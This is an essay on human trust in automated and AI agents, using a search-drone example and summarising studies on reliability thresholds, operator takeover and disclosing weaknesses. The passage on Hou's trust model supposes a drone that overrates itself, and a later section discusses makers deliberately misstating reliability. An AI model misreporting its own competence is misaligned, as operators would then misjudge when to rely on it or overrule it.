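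This scoring ignores the size of each effect, so a trivial benefit in a large experiment can score 1 while a substantial one in a small experiment scores 0. Rein and colleagues, who worked on air traffic control for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using the size of each effect in standard deviations. They dropped studies without a suitable comparison and added three others, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero benefit at 65% reliability, but the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped.

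Even that estimate depends on two studies by one research group, which used very similar simulated flying tasks. They supplied the only nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. Several that were 64% reliable worsened performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations when people were operating a simulated drone. In a visual search task, aids that were 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations.

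The crossover varies because it depends on how people respond to good and bad advice. In an air traffic task described by Loft (2023) in *Automated decision aids*, people with an aid were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 25, the two effects balance when the aid is right about 71% of the time. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 10 points, they balance at 50%.

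The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), unaided participants were right only 24.6% of the time on one task. With AI predictions, they were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on what other information they received. People who also saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of its errors. If those rates held at any level of AI accuracy, an AI that was right about 12% of the time would have matched working alone, and anything more accurate would have improved on it. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people would notice that such an AI was usually wrong. But the 70% figure is clearly much too high for a task that people do this badly.

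*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds another reason for the crossover to vary, which is the overlap between the information the human and the AI use. It models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it isn't. Even a weak AI improves the person's decisions if less than half of the information overlaps, but beyond that a weak AI makes them worse, and the AI has to be more capable to help as the overlap grows. A mediocre thermal camera could therefore help a walker who has searched by eye. A program that analyses a photograph the walker has just looked at would have to be better, because the walker might count the same shadow as evidence twice.

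A poor aid can also be harmless if people mostly ignore it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to detect a signal, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. People gave all the aids too little weight. This wasted much of the benefit of the better aids, but people used the 60% aid almost as well as they could have because it deserved little weight anyway.

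A performance crossover compares people who have an aid with people who don't, so it doesn't show whether the human adds anything to the machine. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 74 studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did better on average than humans alone, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*. Combinations tended to beat both partners when the human was better than the AI. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the machine. If so, an expert could benefit from working with a weaker agent, while a beginner might do best to let an excellent one work without intervening.

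### Trust against self-confidence

The rule compares the drone with the walkers, so the coordinator's opinion of the walkers matters as much as their opinion of the drone. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern in 1994. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2016) summarises their finding as people often doing without automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. The decision rule reduces to this comparison when monitoring the agent takes as much effort as doing the task oneself.

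Both sides of the comparison are beliefs, so either can be wrong. Suppose the walkers are actually right 65% of the time, but the coordinator thinks they are right 80% of the time. With the original costs, the coordinator's threshold is 70% when it should be 55%, so they reject a drone that they correctly expect to be right 65% of the time. A better briefing about the drone would not help, because their trust in it is already calibrated.

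A coordinator can easily make this mistake because teams may test a new drone much more carefully than they have ever tested themselves. The maker might report that the drone found 17 of 20 hidden volunteers, while nobody knows how many the walkers would have found. The team could find out by hiding 20 people on the same ground and sending walkers to look for them.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that people can turn on and off. A small body of research suggests that the decision to use the second kind depends on a combination of trust and self-confidence, not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task. If this holds up, a maker who improves a drone shouldn't expect more operators to use it until those operators learn that it has improved.

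### What operators say they would accept

The minimum accuracy that operators say they need depends on what counts as a correct result, although asking them for it seems simpler than inferring it from their choices. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. The warnings didn't appear on the radar display at the time, and the FAA was considering showing them to the controller working there. Controllers generally believed that the software produced an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts.

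Rein and colleagues calculated the software's reliability in two ways for the same set of warnings. It was above 72%, the top of their interval for the crossover, when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the software had correctly ignored, and below 39%, the bottom of the interval, when they counted none of those pairs. They concluded that they couldn't set a clear standard of accuracy for operational use without more input from controllers.

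The maker of a search drone could raise its reported accuracy by testing it over empty car parks. A coordinator who asks for "90%" may be imagining difficult ground, while the maker's average includes the car parks. It would be more useful to ask the coordinator how many missed people and false sightings they would tolerate in 100 sectors like their own. The designers of Auto-GCAS avoided this problem by finding the pilots' limit in flight, which gave them the 1.5-second rule.

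An organisation can also set the threshold for its operators. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in which 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used four simulated drones to find enemy air defences. The drones gave each possible target a confidence score, and under the rules of engagement a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check a score against each drone's own sensor data. In some missions, the researchers made the scores misleading, so participants could follow the rule exactly and still attack a decoy. A score of 80% is a safe basis for such a rule only if about 80% of the targets with that score are real.

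Operators may also want to check a report before deciding whether to accept it. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were genuine. Participants ignored many of the unreliable alarms when they couldn't check them. They ignored far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort, but began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. These participants responded to a low success rate by checking the system's reports if they had time and ignoring them if they didn't, a pattern that a survey offering only "accept" and "reject" would miss.

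### Taking back control

So far the coordinator has made one decision per sector, but an operator who supervises an agent continuously can change their mind at any moment. In the IMPACTS homeostasis model, developed by Ming Hou and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada, a system should keep trust within limits, much as a thermostat controls temperature. IMPACTS stands for intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security, the qualities the model requires of a trustworthy agent.

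Hou's *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* describes how such a system would work. It estimates the operator's trust by starting with their dispositional trust, measured before the mission, and adjusting it for the situation and for any difference between what the operator expected of the agent and what it did. It also estimates how much trust the agent deserves, partly from the agent's self-assessment. A "trust comparator" compares the two estimates, and if the gap is too large in either direction, the system tries to repair it. For example, a robot that arrives late because it lost its GPS signal might apologise, explain the delay, and suggest that the operator steer it until the signal returns.

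The design's weak point is its reliance on the agent's assessment of itself. Suppose the coordinator trusts a drone at 0.5 and the drone's actual trustworthiness is also 0.5, but the drone rates itself at 0.8. The system would detect undertrust and try to raise the coordinator's trust. If it succeeded, the coordinator would overtrust the drone. The design also needs a measure of trust that works during a mission and uses the same scale as trustworthiness. Hou lists building and evaluating a prototype as future work. Experts in a large military exercise responded well to a decision aid based on the seven qualities, but the exercise didn't test the comparator.

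*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* applies the model to real flights. The aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land using software from the Canadian company Ribbit. A test pilot on board or on the ground could take over. Three test engineers and two test pilots reviewed data from about 200 hours of testing and rated from 0 to 1 how much they had trusted the aircraft and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. The pilot would be expected to take over when the first rating fell below the second.

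| Phase | Trust needed | What affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Low speed and simple movements, but the pilot sometimes grew impatient |
| Take-off | Rose steadily | Speed, vibration, wind and many things to watch at once |
| Cruise | Settled at a lower level | Steady flight, more precise than the pilot's |
| Landing | Highest | A difficult task with more motion and less control |

During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that turned the software off. This fits the decision rule, under which a more serious failure raises the threshold towards the pilot's own success rate. Closer monitoring raises it further. But the rule can't explain everything the crews reported. In one type of test, where the aircraft had to rock back and forth with increasing force, pilots tolerated stronger movements when they were flying, although they knew that the software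 had finer control and could stay within safe limits. They may have needed to feel in control, and the rule doesn't include that need.

A takeover during taxiing is poor evidence of distrust, because a pilot can reject an agent without doubting its ability. The software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would, and pilots sometimes took over when the test was about something other than taxiing. In the rule, waiting for a slow agent raises the threshold for accepting it. The increase is the amount of waiting divided by G + L, so a small delay matters most when little is at stake. If G + L is 4, one extra unit of waiting raises the threshold by 25 percentage points.

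The crews' experience with ordinary autopilots probably increased their trust in the new system before they first used it. It may also have led them to expect better performance, and so to need more trust before accepting it. In that case, a favourable first impression could make operators more willing to start using an agent but quicker to take over when it performs worse than they expected.

The study's ideas are useful, but its evidence is weak. Nobody recorded trust during the 200 hours of flights, only what the aircraft and crew did. The five participants had flown the tests themselves and knew how each one ended. They inferred their trust partly from when the pilot had switched the software off and from signs such as hovering hands. Curves drawn this way will tend to cross wherever the pilot took over, so they can't be used to test whether trust falling below the threshold causes a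 takeover. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, and another, Hou, helped to develop the model. The authors acknowledge that the ratings were made afterwards and that their approach can't yet predict trust numerically.

Taking over may lower trust further. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) modelled the trust of people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a tracking task. In the fitted model, trust fell after people interrupted the robot and could rise after the robot asked for help. An operator who takes over once might therefore do so more readily next time, even if the robot has made no further mistakes. However, people may interrupt because they are already losing trust, so the interruption may not cause the drop.

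### Agents rejected before anyone can test them

Initial trust matters most when it decides whether the operator will use the agent at all. Suppose the coordinator's threshold is 70% and the drone is right 80% of the time, but a neighbouring team says it is right only 60% of the time. The coordinator believes them and sends walkers. With the original effort figures, this wastes four units of effort on every sector, since the walkers are no more accurate than the drone. The coordinator also never sees the drone search, which could show that the neighbours are wrong.

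Overrating an agent, by contrast, can correct itself. If a drone is right 60% of the time but the neighbours say 80%, the coordinator will use it and begin to see its failures, though correction may be slow. Over the years, a rescue service should therefore expect to discard overrated agents more often than it rediscovers underrated ones.

A wrong description has this effect only if the threshold lies between the stated figure and the true one. A coordinator with a threshold of 50% would use the drone despite the complaint, and one with a threshold of 90% would reject it even with accurate information. This may help explain why, in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments, people who heard that an aid was 60% reliable used it about as much as everyone else. They had to do two tasks at once, so working without the aid took a lot of effort and their thresholds were probably low.

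Laboratory experiments tend to understate the problem because participants usually see what the aid would have done, while the coordinator learns nothing about a drone that is never used. Schuler describes a study by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified ships and then saw an automated aid's answer, which they could accept or ignore. Their use of the aid rose slowly when its reliability improved and fell further when its reliability declined. In a later study, people used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

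One remedy is to try the agent when little is at stake. If a wrong result has no bad consequences, as in an exercise with hidden volunteers, and the other figures stay the same, the coordinator's threshold falls from 70% to 40%. The coordinator can then sensibly use a drone they expect to be right 60% of the time.

The trial has to be long enough, though. Suppose the coordinator gives the neighbours' complaint as much weight as 20 past searches, 12 of them successful, and updates their estimate with the Beta model. The table below shows the probability that a drone with a true success rate of 80% will bring the estimate above 70%. The last column assumes that the coordinator gives the complaint the weight of only four searches.

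| Searches in the trial | Chance of acceptance if the complaint weighs 20 | Chance of acceptance if it weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 68% |
| 30 | 61% | 87% |
| 60 | 87% | 96% |

If there is a credible complaint about a good drone, a short demonstration will usually fail to get the drone accepted. It may also do harm if people remember that the drone "had its chance". With 60 searches, the coordinator who takes the complaint seriously would accept the good drone 87% of the time. The chance of accepting a drone that was really right only 60% of the time would be about 1%.

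A trial can be worthwhile even if the coordinator thinks the drone will probably fail it. The decision rule leaves this out because it doesn't include the value of what the coordinator might learn for later searches. Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the drone is right 80% of the time, and otherwise expects it to be right 60% of the time. The average is 64%, below the coordinator's threshold. If each of the 60 trial searches takes one unit of monitoring, the trial's expected benefit makes up for that monitoring after about 90 later sectors. A team that searches hundreds of sectors a year should therefore run the trial, but a team that searches ten might reasonably skip it.

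The team could also fly the drone over sectors that walkers are searching anyway. The coordinator would rely on the walkers' reports and compare the drone's results with them later. This tests the drone in real weather and on real ground, but walkers make mistakes too. If they report a sector as clear and the drone reports a person there, the team has to go back and look before deciding which was wrong.

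A coordinator can also learn from people who already use the agent. Someone with a lower threshold, perhaps because they have fewer walkers, may have flown the same drone all winter and collected results. Those results are useful only if they include the failures and come from similar ground. Teams with open moorland are more likely to keep a drone that struggles in woodland, so its users' average results may be better than a team with a lot of forest would get.

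Making people's use of an agent visible can reduce how much they gain from it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes workers who received advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time, which none of them could beat alone. All of them became more accurate with the advice, but they improved less when others could see how much they relied on it. Of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI with its help, about one in four failed to do so when their reliance was visible. If a coordinator loses four units by looking dependent on the drone, their threshold rises from 70% to 80%. A rescue service could avoid this by sharing the drone's results from every team without naming the coordinators who chose to use it.

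## Whether announcing weaknesses helps a weak agent

If a mediocre drone gets a trial, the engineer can tell the coordinator that it often misses people under trees, or let the coordinator find out. Two theories make opposite predictions about which choice will give the coordinator a better opinion of the drone.

### Assimilation and contrast

According to *assimilation theory*, people adjust what they perceive to match what they expected. A coordinator who has heard that the drone is poor will rate it lower than one who heard praise and watched the same flights, so modest claims lower its rating. According to *contrast theory*, people judge the drone by the gap between what they expected and what they experienced. A coordinator who expected little is pleasantly surprised when the drone finds someone, so modest claims raise its rating.

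A simple formula covers both theories. Let x be the rating that the drone would get from someone who had heard nothing about it, and c the rating that the claim leads people to expect. The coordinator's rating is then

x + k(c − x)

Under assimilation k is positive, and under contrast it is negative. The table uses invented values, with x at 65 out of 100.

| Claim (c) | Rating under assimilation (k = 0.2) | Rating under contrast (k = −0.2) |
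|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 68 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 | 70 | 60 |

An accurate description makes no difference under either theory. Contrast theory predicts a benefit only from understating the agent's abilities, although an accurate description avoids the penalty for exaggerating them.

The Beta model is a form of assimilation, because a report always pulls the estimate towards the reported value. But the model describes how often people expect the drone to succeed, while contrast theory is mostly about how satisfied they are with it. Both could be true of the same coordinator, who might be delighted with the drone and still underestimate how often it succeeds.

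*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence for each theory. People rated an interactive system higher after reading a good review of it and lower after a bad one, as assimilation predicts. But users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa who came across its hidden jokes began to expect more of it, and were disappointed when they reached its limits. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) also supports assimilation, since people who believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to them rated their own performance higher, though they made about as many errors as people without the supposed AI.

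### The competence-metaphor experiments

Khadpe and colleagues tested the two theories with a travel-booking chatbot. They told each participant that the bot was modelled on a certain kind of person, which suggested how competent and how warm it would be.

| | Low warmth | High warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Low competence | Inexperienced teenager | Toddler |
| High competence | Shrewd travel executive | Trained professional travel assistant |

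A fifth group read no metaphor. The 140 participants then chatted with the bot to choose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who answered from a fixed database and didn't know which metaphor the participant had read. The researchers had excluded another 13 people who suspected the bot was a person.

Participants rated the bot's usability and warmth on five-point scales before and after the chat. Afterwards they also rated how likely they were to keep using it and how willing they were to cooperate with it and help it.

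| Average rating | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

These results support contrast theory for competence. The difference in intention to adopt is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few words of description. Differences in the conversations can't easily explain it, because the kinds of words people used didn't differ significantly between the groups.

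The results for warmth partly fit assimilation theory. People who had read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate (4.23 against 3.85) and chatted for about four minutes longer. However, the metaphor's warmth had no detectable effect on their intention to adopt the bot, or on how warm they found it afterwards, which is the effect assimilation theory most directly predicts.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes. The usability ratings don't fit this explanation well, because even people who read high-competence metaphors found the bot more usable than they had expected (3.58 against 3.10). The bot exceeded expectations by a wider margin in the low-expectation group. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from exceeding low expectations, but does not show a penalty for falling short of high ones.

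A second experiment varied the size of the gap, with 120 people split equally between five warm metaphors and a group without one. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for a "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for a "trained professional". The toddler metaphor scored significantly higher than the other three, which didn't differ detectably from one another. Desire to cooperate was also highest for the toddler, at 4.50, but lowest for the next metaphor up, a "middle schooler", at 3.52. There is clear evidence of a benefit at the bottom of the scale, but little evidence that scores decline steadily above it.

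People who heard no metaphor judged the bot about as competent as a recent graduate, so "recent graduate" was the most accurate of the five descriptions. It did about as well as the slightly exaggerated "trained professional", and only the wildly inaccurate "toddler" did much better. Groups of 20 can reveal only large differences, but these results give little support for candour.

The experiments also provide little evidence about weak agents, because the bot always performed at human level. A coordinator who was told that a drone finds 65% of people can't be pleasantly surprised when it does. Khadpe and colleagues suggest repeating the work with less competent agents. Such an experiment should test an accurate description of the agent as well as one that understates its ability and one that overstates it.

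### Attracting users and keeping them

In a third experiment, 80 people rated how likely they were to try the bot, without using it. Competent metaphors scored 2.95 and incompetent ones 1.50. The "trained professional" scored 3.35 and the "toddler" only 1.63, although people had liked the "toddler" best after using the bot. Claims of competence may therefore attract people who later stop using the agent, though no experiment followed the same people through both stages.

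Khadpe and colleagues propose attracting people with a metaphor that makes the agent sound competent, then lowering their expectations as soon as they start. The agent might say that it is still learning, or introduce itself as a trainee who will become a professional. They didn't test this, and someone who expected a professional may feel tricked when they meet a trainee. In a rescue service, the manager who buys the drone might hear the first description and the coordinator the second, and the two are likely to discuss what they were told.

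Other experiments suggest that modest claims don't always put people off. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told 64 people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance at identifying letters. The negative description called the system untested, "unreliable" and "risky". There was no AI in either case, but people expected to do better with the supposed AI whichever description they had read.

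The researchers then gave the negative description to 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This group rated their expected performance with the AI at 4.59 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, while the others rated theirs at 5.11. Even people who had shown that they understood the warning expected the AI to help slightly. A coordinator who just nods during a briefing may therefore not have understood the drone's weaknesses, and the engineer could check by asking them to explain when they would send walkers instead.

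Exaggeration doesn't always backfire either. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students did the same clicking task three times with the same ordinary mouse. The researchers falsely told them that AI was predicting their movements in one round and reading signals from their bodies in another. Students expected to do better with the supposed AI. Afterwards, their ratings of workload and usability shifted neither towards those expectations nor away from them, and their speed and accuracy didn't detectably change.

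A sample of 28 can't rule out small effects. Contrast theory also requires people to notice a gap between what they expected and what they got, and a mouse that works normally gives no sign that its AI is missing. The coordinator might likewise keep believing a false claim that a drone can see through trees, because they rarely learn whom the drone missed.

### Preparing people for errors

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that really was poor. It highlighted sentences in emails that it classed as meeting requests. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint them. They tried three ways of preparing users:

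- an *accuracy indicator*, which showed the 50% figure on a gauge and in words;
- an *example-based explanation*, which listed four sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including one it arguably got wrong;
- a *control slider*, with which users could choose between more missed requests and more false alarms.

The first study analysed answers from 116 people, who tried a short demonstration before seeing one or more of these. Those who saw the indicator, which stated plainly that the assistant was 50% accurate, lowered their estimate of its accuracy from about 77% to about 68%, only a third of the way to the true figure. Those who didn't see it put the accuracy at 79%. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

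In the second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both were right on half the emails, but one gave eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other gave two false alarms and missed eight requests. People thought the first version was right 71% of the time and the second 58%. People can easily ignore a wrong highlight, but when the assistant misses a request, they have to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand.

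Preparation increased acceptance only for the version that missed more requests. On a seven-point scale, people who had seen one of the three techniques rated it 5.23, while unprepared people rated it 4.56. For the other version, prepared people were slightly less accepting, at 5.57 against 6.02, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that preparation helps when a system would otherwise disappoint users.

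That conclusion fits contrast theory, but the evidence is weak. The researchers found no significant effect across both versions together, and the positive result relied on an unprepared group of only 23 people. The slider had the clearest effect, while the accuracy indicator, which announces the weakness most directly, had a weaker one (p < 0.1). The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the slider appears to have given people a feeling of control without changing what the assistant did. None of this preparation made people detectably faster or more accurate.

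The participants could see what the assistant had missed, because they read every email. A coordinator usually can't see whom a drone has missed, so a warning about misses may do little to prevent disappointment. It is still the most important warning to give, because the coordinator is unlikely to learn from experience that the drone misses people.

### Training teams on an agent's shortcomings

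Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, spent longer preparing their teams. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a member of the research staff following a script in another room.

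Ten teams received "calibration training". Their slides described the agent as "still in development", warned that it was prone to mistakes, and advised the teams to persist with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the team to resend the message because the agent might be malfunctioning. Another ten teams practised with a pilot that asked for and shared information promptly, and the last ten had standard training.

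The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, but the equipment or the agent failed in the later ones. In one, the pilot kept failing to understand messages. In the last, a simulated hijacking sent the aircraft towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot reported that it was on course.

After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot". Trust held steady in the teams that had received calibration training, and by the end it was significantly higher than in either of the other groups. A longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no such difference. The teams with calibration training overcame no more of the agent's failures than teams with standard training, whereas the teams that had practised prompt communication overcame more.

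Johnson and colleagues think the warning prepared people for failures, so they damaged trust less. That may be right, but trust can stay steady without matching how reliable the pilot is. Every group had the same faulty pilot, and the teams that lost trust in it may have judged it correctly. Nobody measured trust before the first mission, so we can't tell whether the training lowered initial expectations. The training also combined a warning, a practice failure and advice to persist, any of which could have produced the result.

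The lack of a performance benefit makes sense because only the pilot could steer, so the others had to keep working with it or give up. Knowing an agent's weaknesses helps most when the operator has another option, as the coordinator does with walkers.

### Whether learners get more tolerance

Calling an agent "still in development" also implies that it will improve. *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves in a parental role towards a developing machine teammate. The pilots would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might not lose trust in it after an unethical act. They probably would lose trust once they felt that it had matured. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or planned to.

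This tolerance makes sense if the pilots do train the machine, since some of its mistakes would reflect their teaching. But a coordinator can't teach a drone whose software only the maker can change. If they excuse its misses as part of learning, they will go on overestimating it. The pilot in Johnson's experiment didn't learn either, despite being "in development".

The pilots were also predicting their own reactions. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people worked with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations, then discussed it in focus groups. They trusted it less afterwards, though still enough to let it perform tasks, and neither apologies nor denials repaired the damage. Khadpe's third experiment is another reason for doubt. People rated how likely they were to cooperate with an agent and tolerate its errors,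 and agents described with low-competence metaphors scored 1.58, compared with 2.80 for high-competence ones. People may be more tolerant of a learner only if they feel responsible for teaching it.

A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks compares supervising an autonomous agent to handling a dog. For a drone with fixed software, this comparison works better than one to parenthood, because a handler plans around a dog's limits and doesn't expect it to outgrow them. The pilot also points out that an agent's unexpected actions can be correct, whereas aircrews have traditionally treated surprises as malfunctions. A vague warning that the drone "sometimes malfunctions" could strengthen that habit and lead operators to overrule the drone when it is right.

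### From tolerance to overtrust

Admitting mistakes can raise trust too far. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), a robot gave some wrong answers, then acknowledged its errors and apologised. About 84% of participants said this increased their trust, and a similar share came to see the robot as more reliable. The admission was evidence that the robot would report the mistakes it detected, but not that it made fewer mistakes.

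An engineer's candour could mislead a coordinator in a similar way. An engineer who volunteers that the drone struggles under trees seems honest, so the coordinator may give more weight to everything else they say. That is a mistake if the engineer also says the drone works in snow but has never tested it there.

Vague warnings can make people wary of good advice as well as bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged answers from an AI reduced people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not improve their accuracy. To improve decisions, a warning has to help people tell which answers to doubt.

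Suppose again that the drone is right in 95% of moorland sectors and 65% of woodland ones, while walkers are right in 85% of both. Half the ground is moor, and the coordinator picks whichever seems more accurate.

| What the coordinator hears | What they do | Sectors wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's right 95% of the time" | Use the drone everywhere | 20 |
| "It's right 80% of the time" | Send walkers everywhere | 15 |
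| "It's right 95% of the time on moor and 65% in woodland" | Use the drone on moor and walkers in woodland | 10 |

Given the 80% average, the coordinator rejects the drone even where it is better than the walkers. The last description reveals a more serious weakness, but the coordinator still uses the drone for half the work.

Research on this kind of disclosure is recent. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) examines how to communicate an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Participants said what share of their bonus they would give up to receive the AI's suggestions. This may measure acceptance better than a rating, though the payment was hypothetical. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns telling laypeople about a model's limitations, notes that early cues can anchor how people think about a system. This is a reason to disclose the woodland problem before the first flight.

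### Understating on purpose

If a maker describes a good drone as a poor one, hoping to repeat the success of the "toddler", a coordinator who believes the description will undertrust the drone, and a search may miss someone it would have found. Von Felten and colleagues argue that exaggerated claims about AI undermine users' autonomy by shaping expectations that the system may not meet. Deliberate understatement is open to a similar objection, even if the drone later turns out better than expected, because the coordinator decides on the basis of a figure that the maker knows is wrong.

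Whether it is safer to understate an agent's reliability depends on the alternative to using it. Overtrust can kill, but undertrust can do more than waste effort. On the moor, sending walkers instead of the drone triples the number of wrong results. The coordinator also knows the stakes of a particular search better than the maker does, and can allow for them by raising the acceptance threshold. If the maker has secretly lowered the reliability figure, the coordinator unknowingly adds a second safety margin.

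Understatement is also hard to keep up. Kocielnik and colleagues expected deception to work less well for software that people use repeatedly, because users eventually see how it performs. A coordinator who finds that a drone rated at 60% accuracy is right 80% of the time may add 20 points to the maker's next figure. If the maker then warned honestly that a new model was right only 65% of the time, the coordinator would expect 85%.

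An engineer who wants to be modest can say how little testing there has been instead of giving a false figure. A drone that found 17 of 20 volunteers has a measured success rate of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. A coordinator who knows this can still start from 85%, but should give the report no more weight than 20 searches of their own.
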